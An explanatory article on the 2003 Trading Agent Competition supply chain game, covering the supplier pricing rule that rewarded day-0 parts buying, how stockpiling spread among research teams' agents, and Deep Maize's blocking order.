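# The Trading Agent Competition supply chain game and the day-0 procurement episode

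## The game: six software agents running computer factories

The Trading Agent Competition supply chain management game (TAC SCM) is a simulated market in which six computer programs, called agents, run rival companies that assemble personal computers. Research teams write the agents, and a game server simulates the suppliers who sell parts and the customers who buy the finished machines. Teams first competed in 2003. That year many entrants noticed that the suppliers' pricing rule made parts cheapest on the first simulated day, day 0. Their agents began ordering a large share of the parts for the whole game that day, before they had seen how many computers customers would want. When many agents in a game did this, they tended to lose money. One team responded with an order that shut the other agents out. The organisers had to rewrite the rules twice, for 2004 and for 2005, to eliminate the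 problem.

### Origin and aims

Kiekintveld and Reeves write in *Trading Agent Competition Demo* that the Trading Agent Competition began in 2000 and ran every year after that. In its original game, agents assembled trips for clients from flights, hotel rooms and event tickets. Eriksson, Finne and Janson (2006), of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, wrote that the competition was meant to spur good research into realistic trading problems. They also warned that entrants in such contests may come to care more about winning than about testing hypotheses.

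Norman Sadeh of Carnegie Mellon University conceived the supply chain game in 2002, and his university and the Swedish institute designed and built the first version together. This history comes from *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010), a retrospective by Sadeh and two researchers who had also entered agents. Sadeh wanted to draw AI researchers towards a problem that real companies have. A real supply chain consists of separate, self-interested firms with no central planner. They must buy and sell in several markets at once and commit money before they know what demand will be.

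The retrospective lists the original goals as realism and generality, uncertainty and incomplete information, strategic interaction, and simplicity. It adds that the rules had to encourage strategic behaviour "and yet be free of unintended exploitable weaknesses". Those two demands are hard to meet together, since a program that searches for profitable strategies will find the unintended ones too. The wording dates from 2010, after the designers had spent two seasons dealing with such weaknesses, so it may partly reflect hindsight. In the summer of 2003 the public emphasis was on realism. A press release from AAAI, the American scientific society for artificial intelligence, reported Sadeh's view that the organisers had thought the simulation through carefully and that it was running well. By then, twenty teams had come through the first heats.

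### Parts, suppliers and factories

Every computer in the game needs one processor, one motherboard, one memory module and one hard disk. Processors come in two brands, Pintel and IMD, each in a fast and a slow version. A processor fits only a motherboard of its own brand. Memory and disks each come in two sizes. There are ten components in all, and an agent can build and sell sixteen models of computer (four processors times two memory sizes times two disk sizes).

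Eight suppliers each make two of these components. Each processor comes from one supplier, and every other component comes from two. Pardoe and Stone report in *TacTex-03*, their paper on the University of Texas entry, that a supplier can initially make 500 units a day of each of its components, and that this capacity then varies randomly from day to day. Together, the suppliers can therefore make 8,000 parts a day at the start of the game, enough for 2,000 computers.

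The six factories are identical. Each has 2,000 production cycles a day, and a typical computer takes five or six of them. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) uses an average of 5.5 and puts the output of all six factories at 2,181 computers a day. Supply and factory capacity are fairly well matched if each supplier is counted as producing 500 units per component, as Pardoe and Stone do. Ketter and colleagues, who built the University of Minnesota's agent, counted 500 units per supplier instead. This gave them half the supply, and they concluded that parts would usually run short before factory capacity did.

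### One simulated day

A game runs for 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each, or 55 minutes. All trade goes through requests for quotes (RFQs). A buyer sends an RFQ for a given item, quantity and delivery date, sellers reply with offers, and the buyer accepts or rejects them. An accepted offer becomes an order. Agents buy from suppliers and sell to customers. The suppliers and customers are programs that follow fixed policies set out in the rules.

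At the start of a day the server sends each agent a bundle of messages. They contain the day's new customer requests, the customer orders that the agent won with yesterday's bids, the suppliers' answers to the requests it sent yesterday, and notice of any parts that have arrived. The agent then has what remains of the 15 seconds to make five decisions, which Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, list as follows:

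1. which requests to send to suppliers;
2. which of the suppliers' offers to accept;
3. which computers to build, given the parts in stock and the capacity of the factory;
4. which finished computers to ship, and against which orders;
5. which customer requests to bid on, and at what price.

A customer's request names a model, a quantity, a due date, a penalty for lateness and a reserve price, which is the most the customer will pay. All six agents see the same requests but not one another's bids. The lowest bid wins if it is no higher than the reserve price. According to SIGecom Exchanges' *Editor's Note* (2004), a winner that ships late but within five days of the due date loses part of its payment to the penalty. After five days the customer cancels the order, and the agent earns nothing and owes the maximum penalty.

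To buy components, an agent may send each supplier up to ten requests a day. The supplier repeatedly picks an agent at random and answers the next request on that agent's list until no requests remain. If it expects to have the full quantity ready in time, it offers that. Otherwise it can make a partial offer (fewer units on the requested date), an earliest complete offer (the full quantity at a later date), or both, but the agent may accept only one. The price depends on how much uncommitted capacity the supplier has before the delivery date. A supplier with plenty to spare may charge as little as half the component's base price, its price in the game's catalogue.

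Each agent ends the day by sending the server two schedules. One lists what its factory will assemble from the parts in stock, and the other assigns finished computers to customer orders. The server carries out both the next day.

Agents learn little about their rivals during the game. Each day they see the highest and lowest price at which each computer model sold the day before. Every twenty days a market report gives the quantity of each component that the suppliers made and sold, and the quantity and average price of each computer model sold. No agent sees another agent's stock, its orders or what it paid for them.

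The rules on money and stock turned out to matter a good deal. *Toward the Development of an Intelligent Agent for the Supply Chain Management* (McMillen 2003), a Minnesota thesis finished a few weeks before the first qualifying games, describes them as they then stood. An agent starts with an empty bank account and can go into debt without limit, paying interest on its debts and earning interest on its balance. It pays for parts when they arrive, so placing an order costs nothing on the day. It can also store any quantity of parts or computers indefinitely, free of charge.

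### Customer demand

Customer demand for computers depends mainly on Q, the expected number of customer requests per day. At the start of each game, the server draws Q from the range 80 to 320, with every value equally likely. The actual number of requests each day is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean Q. When Q is 200, the daily number typically differs from Q by about 14.

Q itself moves. Each day the server multiplies it by a trend factor τ and keeps the result between the two limits:

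Q(next day) = min(320, max(80, τ × Q))

The trend τ starts at 1, which leaves demand unchanged. Every day the server adds a random amount between −0.01 and +0.01 to τ, keeping τ between 0.95 and 1/0.95 (about 1.053).

The random steps change the trend directly and the level only through the trend, so growth and decline both persist. A trend that stays at 1.03 doubles demand in 24 days. Once Q reaches the ceiling of 320, it stays there until enough downward steps have brought τ below 1, and the reverse happens at the floor. Games therefore tend to have either high or low demand. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues generated 200,000 demand histories from these formulas and averaged the requests per day in each. The averages had a mean of 196 and a standard deviation of 77.4, and many were near the two extremes, with somewhat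 more at the low end. They attribute this skew to the multiplication in the formula. A given percentage change moves Q further when Q is large, so demand leaves high levels faster than low ones.

Each request is for 1 to 20 computers, with an average of 10.5. Customers therefore ask for about 840 computers a day when Q is at its minimum and 3,360 when it is at its maximum. The daily supply of parts is enough for roughly 2,000.

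What they will pay varies as well. The server draws each reserve price evenly from between 0.75 and 1.25 times the summed base prices of the computer's components. For one model whose parts had a combined base price of $1,850, that meant a maximum somewhere between about $1,390 and $2,310. If p is the selling price as a multiple of the summed base prices, the number of computers that customers will buy per day is

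10.5 × Q × (1.25 − p) / 0.5, for p between 0.75 and 1.25

At p = 1, customers will buy half of the computers they asked for. Cutting the price below 0.75 doesn't increase total sales, because every customer is already willing to buy. It only moves sales from one agent to another. If demand stays near its floor throughout a game, six agents with parts for a combined 2,000 computers a day cannot sell them all at any price.

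Ketter and colleagues report two games that show how strongly customer demand affects profits. The first averaged 99 customer requests a day and the second 300, and five of the six agents were the same in both. Every agent lost money in the first game, with losses from $10.4 million to $39.8 million. Every agent made a profit in the second, from $7.9 million to $31.2 million. RedAgent, the McGill University entry that went on to win the 2003 tournament, lost $38 million in the first game and made almost $31 million in the second. The Minnesota team picked these games to illustrate low and high demand, so the results can't be treated as averages, but such a large swing for a strong agent is hard to attribute to skill.

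An agent can try to forecast demand from the customer requests it has seen. Pardoe and Stone found by simulation that games with a small first batch of requests have markedly fewer requests in total than games with a large one. But the first batch arrives on the second day, so an agent sends its day-0 requests to suppliers before seeing any customer requests.

### Scoring

An agent's score is its profit, measured as its bank balance at the end of the last day. Organisers average the scores over many games so that lucky demand in one game does not decide a round. Any parts or computers still in the warehouse count as worth nothing, a rule the designers chose to reflect a product line that the industry retires after a year and to punish hoarding. The rule can also push prices down. Once an agent has paid for parts, or committed itself to paying, it does better to sell the computers at almost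 any price than to keep them. If several agents hold too much stock at once, each has reason to undercut the others.

### Some terms from game theory

Each agent's profit depends on what the other five do, so how good a strategy is depends on the strategies it faces. The researchers who later analysed the 2003 tournament used some standard terms for this, which an example with two fishing boats can introduce.

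Each morning the two skippers choose, without consulting each other, between a near fishing ground and a far one. A boat alone at the near ground catches $600 of fish, and a boat alone at the far ground catches $400. If both boats choose the same ground, they get $300 each at the near one or $200 each at the far one. The table gives the first boat's earnings and then the second's.

| | Second boat near | Second boat far |
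|---|---|---|
| First boat near | 300, 300 | 600, 400 |
| First boat far | 400, 600 | 200, 200 |

A strategy profile, such as "first boat near, second boat far", lists the strategy each player uses. In TAC SCM, a profile has six entries, one for each agent.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "First near, second far" is an equilibrium because switching would reduce the first boat's earnings from $600 to $200 and the second's from $400 to $300. The reverse arrangement is an equilibrium for the same reason. "Both near" is not, because either boat could raise its earnings from $300 to $400 by going far.

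A player using a mixed strategy chooses between the options at random, with fixed probabilities. If each skipper goes near with probability 0.8, a skipper earns an average of 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 600 = $360 at the near ground and 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = $360 at the far ground. Neither can do better by changing the odds, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in which both play the same strategy. Both skippers would earn more if they agreed to take turns at the near ground, which would average $500 each.

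In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε (the Greek letter epsilon) by changing its strategy alone. If both skippers go near with probability 0.75, each earns $368.75 on average. The most a skipper could earn by switching alone is $375, by going near every day, so this pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to $6.25. This looser notion is useful when researchers can only estimate the payoffs by running the game many times, as in TAC SCM. It also lets them measure how much a choice between strategies matters, because a player who chooses wrongly loses little when ε is small.

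## The 2003 supplier pricing rule and why it rewarded buying on day 0

### The pricing formula

In the 2003 game, the price of a component depends on how much capacity the supplier has free before the delivery date:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / nominal capacity)

Both capacities are totals over the days from the request to the delivery date. Nominal capacity is 500 units for each of those days, and free capacity is the part the supplier has not yet reserved. Actual output drifts from day to day, but suppliers assume 500 units a day when they plan ahead, according to *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game* by Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues. The price rises from half the base price, when the supplier has reserved nothing, to the full base price, when it has reserved all its capacity.

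This rule is reasonable in the middle of a game, since a supplier with idle machines has reason to sell cheaply. But on day 0 every supplier is idle. Free capacity equals nominal capacity for every delivery date, so every component costs half its base price, whether the agent wants it next week or near the end of the game. A later price can equal the day-0 price if the supplier has nothing reserved before the delivery date, but it can't be lower.

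For example, a component has a base price of $1,000, and the supplier can nominally make 15,000 units for delivery by day 30. On day 0 all of them are available, so the price for delivery on day 30 is 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 15,000/15,000) = $500. Once the supplier has reserved 8,000 units, 7,000 are still available, and the next quote for that date is 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 7,000/15,000), or about $767.

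The price also depends on the delivery date. Suppliers schedule each order as late as they can, as Pardoe and Stone explain, so those 8,000 units fill the last sixteen days before day 30 and leave the first fourteen empty. The supplier would still quote $500 for delivery on day 14. It would quote $633 for delivery on day 60, because 8,000 units are a smaller share of the 30,000 it can make by then.

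The size of a request does not affect its own price. Zhang (2005), in *Negotiation Mechanism for TAC SCM Component Market*, quotes the formula from the 2003 specification, and it has no term for the quantity requested. An agent asking for 10,000 units pays the same unit price as an agent asking for ten. What agents paid in the 2003 final suggests that suppliers did not raise their prices in the course of day 0 either, even as they promised capacity to one agent after another. In the figures that Kiekintveld and colleagues compiled, Cornell University's agent bought all its components on day 0 and paid an average of 0.500 times the base price. For the other five finalists, the overall averages imply a day-0 price between 0.48 and 0.51. The $767 quote in the example would therefore go to an agent that asked on day 1 or later. (The period would then be a day shorter, which changes the figure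 by less than $10.)

### How suppliers handled the day's requests

If everyone who bought on day 0 paid half price, the agents were competing that day for early delivery. Each supplier picked at random which agent to answer next. It set capacity aside as soon as it made an offer, before the agent had accepted, so each offer left less capacity for the remaining requests.

Suppose an agent wants 8,800 units by day 30 and the supplier has already set aside 10,000 of the 15,000 it can provide by then. The supplier can offer 5,000 units on day 30 or all 8,800 on day 38.

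A request for 8,800 units was not unusual. Pardoe and Stone's agent, TacTex-03, used that size for its top request for each component. If six agents each rank such a request first, and the supplier happens to draw each of them once, the first agent gets its parts around day 18, the second around day 36 and the sixth around day 106, almost halfway through the game.

Ketter and colleagues give an example of what a bad draw could cost. They entered several versions of their agent in one high-demand game. Two versions sent first-day requests of equal value and set selling prices by the same method. One received offers that let it order parts worth $95 million at base prices, for delivery on day 102 on average, and made $20.8 million. The other ordered $72 million worth, for day 120 on average, and made $7.9 million. We can't tell from a single game how much of that gap was due to the draw, but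 the two agents differed in little else.

### The case for buying early

From the point of view of one agent, the argument for day-0 stockpiling (buying a large share of the game's parts on the first day) went as follows:

1. Components will never be cheaper than they are on day 0.
2. At that price, a computer is profitable to build for any customer. For the model with $1,850 worth of parts, an agent pays $925, and even the customer with the lowest reserve price will pay about $1,390.
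3. Buying early costs nothing extra. The agent pays on delivery and stores parts free of charge, and it can ask for deliveries spread over the whole game.
4. Waiting is risky, because rivals may reserve the capacity first. The price then rises and the early delivery dates go.

An agent should therefore order on day 0 all the parts it expects to turn into computers and sell.

The saving was real. In the 2003 final, the five agents that bought components from day 3 onwards paid on average between 0.63 and 0.80 times the base price for them, by the count of Kiekintveld and colleagues, which is 26% to 59% more than on day 0. (The final was not quite typical, since one finalist was using large orders to shut the others out.)

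The weak point is the assumption that the agent will sell the computers. It must choose a quantity before it knows demand, and the margin on each computer doesn't help if there are too few customers. Estelle and colleagues attach the same condition to their version of the argument, saying that day-0 parts should be profitable unless there is a significant oversupply.

An agent could reduce this risk a little because it sent its requests on day 0 but did not have to accept offers until the next day, when the first customer requests arrived. Pardoe and Stone designed TacTex-03 to use this delay. For each component, it asked each supplier for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 units, 17,050 in all. The next day it predicted total demand from the first customer requests and accepted offers that added up to roughly the amount it wanted. Since each request was half the size of the one before, the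 agent could come close to almost any total between 8,800 and 17,050. However, turning down offers counted against an agent with the supplier. The larger limitation was that the first customer requests showed only initial demand, which could double or halve within a month.

Results from later in 2003 fit this account. Ketter and colleagues examined 40 games from a conference in Pittsburgh that October, choosing the 20 with the most computer orders per agent and the 20 with the fewest. Agents that ordered more parts on the first day tended to finish with more money in the high-demand games (a correlation of 0.54) and less in the low-demand games (−0.32). Agents that bought early were betting on high demand with almost no information about what it would be.

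### Were parts going to be scarce?

The value of buying on day 0 depended on whether parts or customers would be scarcer in the game as a whole. The University of Minnesota team, which built the agent MinneTAC, tried to work this out before the tournament. In his May 2003 thesis, McMillen compared the number of computers that customers would ask for each day with the number that six factories could build and the number that the available parts would allow. The smallest of the three is the bottleneck. For 200 customer requests a day, he calculated 2,100, 2,182 and 1,000 computers respectively, so parts would run out first. Demand would be the bottleneck only below about 95 requests a day, which he expected at the start of about 6% of games.

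The draft rules McMillen worked from had customers paying two to three times the base price of the parts, so he could assume that every request was worth a bid. When Ketter and colleagues repeated the calculation with the final rules, they counted only the half of requests that would be profitable for an agent paying full base price for parts. That cut demand to 1,050 computers a day, but parts were still the bottleneck by a small margin.

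Both calculations use a total capacity of 500 units a day for each supplier, which is half the true figure. According to Zhang, the specification gives every supplier a separate production line, with its own nominal capacity, for each component it makes. Kiekintveld and colleagues also give the capacity per component type, as 500 units a day. At that capacity, the suppliers could make enough parts for 2,000 computers a day.

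| Computers per day | Customer demand | Factory capacity | Parts, as the team counted | Parts, correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMillen | 2,100 | 2,182 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ketter and colleagues | 1,050 | 2,181 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With the correction, parts are still the bottleneck in McMillen's version, but only by 5%, and the share of games that start out short of customers rises from 6% to 46%. In the later version, demand becomes the bottleneck, even at the maximum of 320 requests a day, because half of those requests come to only 1,680 computers. Agents that bought at half price could profitably serve every customer, so the 46% figure applies again for them.

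So parts were not generally scarce. At the long-run average demand of about 196 requests a day, agents that used the entire supply of parts would have had to cut computer prices to about 0.76 times the base price of the parts to sell everything. That price was close to the lowest reserve price of any customer, but it still left a profit on parts bought at half price. In the many games with lower demand, some computers would have gone unsold. Ketter and colleagues write that MinneTAC ordered heavily because they expected a shortage of parts, and that in low-demand games it had too many parts and sold computers at a loss. A correct count would have given them less reason to order so much.

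### Why one agent's stockpiling pushed the others to follow

An agent that prefers to buy gradually has to take whatever capacity the stockpilers leave. Suppose five rivals each order 17,050 units of a processor on day 0, the most that TacTex-03 would request, and want them as soon as possible. Each processor has only one supplier, so the five orders together take 85,250 units, or 170 days of that supplier's nominal output. An agent that waits until day 1 can get none of these processors until about day 171, and will pay over 85% of the base price instead of the 50% it would have paid on day 0. Pardoe and Stone write in the published version of their paper that early buying drives up later prices and so forces other agents to consider the same strategy.

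The random draw also encouraged larger requests, because if an agent split its needs into small requests, a supplier might answer a rival's huge one in between. Estelle and colleagues expected competing agents to ask for larger and larger quantities on day 0, until each was requesting everything it could use in the whole game.

Large orders also left agents with mismatched parts. Many small orders spread a supplier's output among all the agents, but with a few huge orders, one agent gets weeks of production while the rest wait. Each supplier made its own draw, so an agent could come first for Pintel processors and last for the motherboards that fit them. Pardoe and Stone had seen a supplier offer delivery of 8,800 units only a few days before the end of a game, far too late to use most of them. Even confirmed delivery dates were unreliable, because suppliers based them on nominal capacity,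 and Zhang points out that they often delivered late when actual capacity fell below it. Capacity varied at random, regardless of demand or price, so a shortage did not lead suppliers to make more parts.

Agents with surplus parts had a strong incentive to undercut one another. TacTex-03, for example, ignored what it had paid for its parts when it decided which orders to fill, and valued them at their replacement cost. The replacement cost of a part was zero if the agent already had enough to last the game. In the low-demand game described earlier, Ketter and colleagues found that their agent made most of its sales far below 0.75 times the base price of the parts.

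An agent that held back would still have faced those prices, because its rivals' surplus lowered them for everyone, and it would have paid more for its parts. But it would also have had fewer computers to sell, and in a game with low enough demand that could be worth more than the discount. The pricing formula alone isn't enough to tell which effect was larger on average, because that depends on how often demand was low and how many of the other five agents were stockpiling.

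## How early buying spread in the 2003 preliminary rounds

The twenty entrants played three preliminary rounds before the live semifinals and final in August. The qualifying round, from 16 to 27 June, was mainly for debugging, and no agent was eliminated. Two seeding rounds followed, on 7–11 July (60 games per agent) and 14–18 July (66 games per agent). Two agents dropped out between the seeding rounds, and the ranking from the second decided which agents would meet in the semifinals.

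### June and July 2003

Estelle and colleagues, who built the University of Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, later searched the logs of the early games and found that TacTex-03 was the first agent to stockpile. In its first qualifying game, it asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component, enough for 32,000 computers. Many other agents bought a little on day 0 in that round, but none bought so much so soon. TacTex-03 won the round with more than twice the average profit of any other agent, which Pardoe and Stone attribute partly to its being one of the first to order on day 0.

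The Michigan team spotted another early buyer, the University of Western Sydney's Jackaroo, from the sawtooth pattern of its profits, which rose steadily between sharp drops. Jackaroo was placing large orders over the first seven days of the game for delivery at regular intervals, and its profits fell each time it was billed for a delivery.

The table gives average profits in millions of dollars for some of the agents.

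| Agent | Qualifying | Seeding 1 | Seeding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex-03 (Texas) | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| RedAgent (McGill) | 15.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| Botticelli (Brown) | 13.9 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| Jackaroo (Western Sydney) | 14.9 | 35.6 | 19.2 |
| UMBCTAC (Maryland, Baltimore County) | −13.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |
| HarTAC (Harvard) | 12.4 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Deep Maize (Michigan) | 1.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| MinneTAC (Minnesota) | 10.9 | 6.6 | −0.3 |
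| PackaTAC (North Carolina State) | −5.1 | −25.7 | −5.7 |

During the first seeding round, Estelle and colleagues noticed that TacTex-03, Botticelli, RedAgent, UMBCTAC and Jackaroo ordered very large quantities on day 0 and very little afterwards. These agents took the top five places. By the second seeding round, most of the field was stockpiling. Deep Maize came tenth, and its designers confirmed that all nine agents ranked above it were stockpiling.

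Nobody raised early buying on the competition's message boards, possibly because teams thought it too valuable to share. But teams could learn about it from the log the server released after each game, which showed everything the agents had done, including their requests to suppliers. *HarTAC* (Dong, Tai and colleagues, 2004), a paper on the Harvard agent, reports that many teams also practised on public game servers in the months before the competition, and that what the Harvard team learned there greatly influenced its agent's design.

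The July results gave teams good reason to copy the leaders. Pardoe and Stone saw that agents that ordered on day 0 made very high profits when demand was high and lost money when it was low, but their average profits were well above those of other agents. They thought these averages were inflated, because most games included some agents that could not compete with the ones ordering on day 0, and sometimes an agent was missing, which left more customers for the rest. They expected that in a game with six strong agents, agents would run a much higher risk of being left with parts they could not use.

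The scores show only a hint of this. The five early stockpilers averaged $28.0 million in the first seeding round and $24.0 million in the second, but some fall was likely anyway because they had taken the top places in the first round. The eighteen agents that played in both rounds averaged $8.3 million and then $8.8 million, so agents still made money on average after most of them had started stockpiling.

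### How the agents bought components

TacTex-03 aimed to buy most of its parts on day 0. During the preliminary rounds, its designers gave it the method described earlier, in which it chose among the suppliers' offers after the first customer requests had arrived. It asked for everything to be delivered on day 1, which no supplier could manage, so each offered the full quantity on the earliest day it could finish. With this method, TacTex-03 tended to make the highest profits in high-demand games and only modest losses in low-demand ones. It did badly when demand started high and then fell substantially.

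After that, TacTex-03 only topped up its stock. It projected its inventory fifty days ahead and bought more when it expected to have fewer than 750 of a processor or 1,500 of any other component. It used its spare requests to ask for quotes on single units, from which it could work out how busy a supplier was by turning the pricing formula round:

free capacity = 2 × nominal capacity × (1 − price / base price)

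A quote at 80% of the base price, for example, means that 40% of the supplier's capacity before that date is free.

Harvard's HarTAC was more cautious, according to its designers, Dong and colleagues, who call its purchasing "semi-conservative". They had found that rivals' huge orders delayed its parts so much that it started production around day 60 on average, so they planned for 300 computers a day over the remaining 160 days. HarTAC therefore ordered parts for 48,000 computers on day 0, in three batches due at different times. This was 50% more than TacTex-03 had asked for in its first game in June, when no other agent was buying so heavily. If six agents had each ordered as much as HarTAC, they would have taken about 65% of all the parts that suppliers could nominally make in a game.

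HarTAC's designers also gave it a way to sabotage its rivals. It would send one supplier a request so large that filling it would take until the last days of the game, then turn down the offer the next day. Agents that the supplier answered after HarTAC would get delivery dates too late to be useful. HarTAC could still buy its own parts, other than processors, from the second supplier.

Jackaroo's designers started from economic theory. In *Strategic trading agents via market modelling*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2004) modelled computer sales as a variation of a Cournot game, a standard model in which competing firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. They assumed a constant supply of components. Jackaroo depended on early orders, but it spread them over a week and so relied less on the single draw on day 0.

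The Michigan team identified Brown University's Botticelli as one of the heavy day-0 buyers, but the agent's main innovation was in how it bid for customers' orders. In *Botticelli*, Benisch, Greenwald and colleagues treat this bidding as a formal optimisation problem. SIGecom Exchanges describes their solution as an integer program (an optimisation over whole-number choices) that allows for uncertainty in the market.

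RedAgent is harder to classify. It consisted of many simple programs that traded parts, factory time and finished computers in internal markets. Zawadzki (2005), in *An Analysis of RedAgent's Market-based Approach to Supply Chain Management*, reports that it tried to keep at least ten days' expected sales of each component in stock. When it expected to fall below that level on some future day, it asked all the component's suppliers for delivery on that day. The quantity was its expected sales for the rest of the game, subject to two caps, one of which was 3,000 units per request. An agent with this rule can keep buying throughout the game, and Estelle and colleagues wrote that RedAgent did not rely excessively on day 0 in August. Yet they had listed it among the heavy day-0 buyers in July, and Dong and colleagues call it the most successful of the aggressive ones.

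RedAgent probably also bought heavily on day 0 in the high-demand game that Ketter and colleagues analysed. It requested parts worth $132.0 million at base prices, but their table lists only $14.8 million in orders, a figure that is probably missing a digit. The other five agents' discounts are half the value of their orders, as they should be when every part costs half price. RedAgent's discount is listed as $57.4 million, which is exactly half of $114.8 million. If RedAgent did order that much, its restocking rule would have been a fallback for when the early orders failed.

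PackaTAC, from North Carolina State University, relied least on day-0 buying. It kept its stock low and bought parts in small quantities as it sold computers. Dong and colleagues found that it did well when demand was low but lacked the cheap parts to profit fully when demand was high. It lost money in all three preliminary rounds. These losses are only weak evidence against buying gradually, because the agents were new and differed in many other ways. MinneTAC, which its designers say ordered heavily on day 0, came only thirteenth in the second seeding round.

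### The start-effect and the lottery

If most agents wanted most of their parts on the same day, a great deal depended on whom the suppliers happened to answer first. Ketter and colleagues used the term "start-effect" for the combined influence of the day-0 discount and this random order. To study it, they needed a number for how long an agent had to wait for its parts. Their delay measure is the average delivery day, with each request i weighted by its value at base prices:

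delay measure = Σ (valueᵢ × delivery dayᵢ) / Σ valueᵢ

An agent that gets $40 million worth of parts on day 20 and $10 million worth on day 120 has a delay measure of (40 × 20 + 10 × 120) / 50 = 40 days.

The next table gives their figures for the high-demand game. Tabaluka and Eini were versions of MinneTAC. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with parts valued at base prices.

| Agent | Requested on day 0 | Offered on the requested date | Ordered | Delay measure (days) | Final profit |
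|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabaluka | 142.9 | 57.9 | 118.5 | 73.6 | 31.2 |
| RedAgent | 132.0 | 0.0 | 14.8 (probably 114.8) | 91.9 | 30.7 |
| arnoch | 79.0 | 8.0 | 42.2 | 92.4 | 23.2 |
| MinneTAC | 142.9 | 28.3 | 95.5 | 102.4 | 20.8 |
| team2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 8.9 |
| Eini | 142.9 | 21.2 | 72.3 | 119.6 | 7.9 |

The three versions of MinneTAC requested parts of the same value, but suppliers offered Tabaluka more than twice as much on time as either of the other two. Apart from team2, which bought almost nothing on day 0, the agents with shorter delays earned more. Even though customer demand was high, team2 made slightly more than Eini, which had ordered $72 million worth of parts but received them late.

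For a broader test, the Minnesota researchers used the 40 Pittsburgh games, because the agents were robust and their teams had not changed them between games. The researchers ranked games by computer orders per active agent, so a game could count as high-demand partly because some agents were missing. The correlations given earlier between final balance and day-0 orders, 0.54 when demand was high and −0.32 when it was low, come from these games.

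The results for delay are less clear. In low-demand games the correlation between final balance and delay was 0.39, so agents whose parts came later tended to do better. Ketter and colleagues suggest that agents with poor offers ordered less and so were not left with stock they could not sell at a profit. For high-demand games they report a strong relationship between short delays and high balances, but the printed coefficient of .03456 would mean almost no relationship, and in the opposite direction. It looks like a misprint, perhaps for −0.3456.

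The correlations are too weak to support their conclusion that the suppliers' first-day replies are enough to predict the winner of a high-demand game. A coefficient of 0.54 means the size of the day-0 orders accounts for about 29% of the variation in final balances. Some of that may be unrelated to the draw, since better agents may also have ordered more.

In *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman write that the random order in which suppliers considered requests strongly affected how games turned out in 2003. They call this the "lottery effect". They also complain that the emphasis on early buying drew attention away from the problems researchers had hoped to study, such as factory scheduling, bidding for customers and adjusting stock to new information.

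Playing many games evens out this kind of luck. The second seeding round had 66 games, enough to even it out fairly well, but a semifinal had only nine. If the draws in different games are independent, they typically shift an agent's average about 2.7 times as much over nine games as over 66.

### Why Deep Maize held back

The Michigan team had seen from the rules that buying on day 0 was attractive, and expected other teams to notice this too. Even so, in the preliminary rounds its agent, Deep Maize, treated day 0 like any other day, buying enough to meet expected demand and keep some stock in reserve.

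Estelle and colleagues give two reasons. They thought that widespread stockpiling would hurt all the competing agents, and they did not want to encourage it or speed it up. They also thought it would hurt their own agent, Deep Maize, in particular. Much of Deep Maize's work went into projecting customer demand and adjusting to it during a game, and there would be little left to adjust if the agents bought most of their parts at the start.

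Deep Maize's restraint probably did little to slow the others down. TacTex-03 had been stockpiling since its first game, and everyone could see how in the public logs. The restraint also did Deep Maize little harm. It earned far less than the leaders, but eighteen of the twenty agents advanced to the semifinals. Meanwhile, its designers compiled detailed records of what each rival did on day 0, hoping to learn how far early buying had spread and how it was affecting the game.

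## Deep Maize's blocking order in the August 2003 semifinals and final

Estelle and colleagues write that, after much deliberation, they saw stopping the other agents from buying on day 0 as the only way to end the rush to stockpile. Deep Maize would do this with a blocking order, a request so large that a supplier would reserve nearly all its capacity for it and have nothing useful to offer anyone else that day. They thought blocking day 0 would be enough because prices were not especially attractive afterwards.

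### How the order worked

Deep Maize sent each supplier one blocking order for each of its two components. If the supplier had no earlier commitments, the order worked like this:

1. On day 0, Deep Maize asks for 85,000 units by day 30. That is 170 days of the supplier's nominal output, so the supplier can't deliver on time.
2. The supplier makes two offers. One is a partial delivery on day 30 of what it can make by then, at most 14,000 units (28 days of output, since negotiation and shipping take two days). The other is the full 85,000 units around day 172.
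3. The supplier reserves the capacity for these offers until Deep Maize replies. A rival whose request comes up later the same day gets a delivery date after day 172. If it wants 8,800 units, it will get them around day 190, a month before the game ends.
4. On day 1, Deep Maize accepts the partial delivery and declines the full one. The supplier can then sell the remaining capacity, but no longer at day-0 prices.

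In its sabotage, HarTAC used the same trick against one supplier and took no parts from the order. Deep Maize targeted all sixteen combinations of supplier and component, and kept up to a month's output of each at half the base price. Kiekintveld and colleagues later noted that the tactic relied on these cheap partial deliveries. FreeAgent, which blocked rivals in 2004, could not get them.

If every supplier had answered Deep Maize first, it would have received 224,000 components, enough for 56,000 computers. It would have needed about 163 days to sell them with a sixth of the market at average demand, and 190 days remained after day 30. Estelle and colleagues call 14,000 units of each component a large but feasible number to use up.

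In practice it got far fewer, because a blocking order did not affect requests the supplier had already answered. Deep Maize had to wait its turn in the random draw, and it needed two turns with each supplier to block both components. If all five rivals sent full lists of requests, a supplier would answer about five of theirs before Deep Maize's first blocking order and about ten before its second. The order failed outright if the supplier had already committed fifty days of capacity, or 25,000 units, because it could not then finish another 85,000 before the end of the game. In that case the supplier made no full offer and reserved no capacity for one. Three rival requests of 8,800 units each were enough to commit that much capacity.

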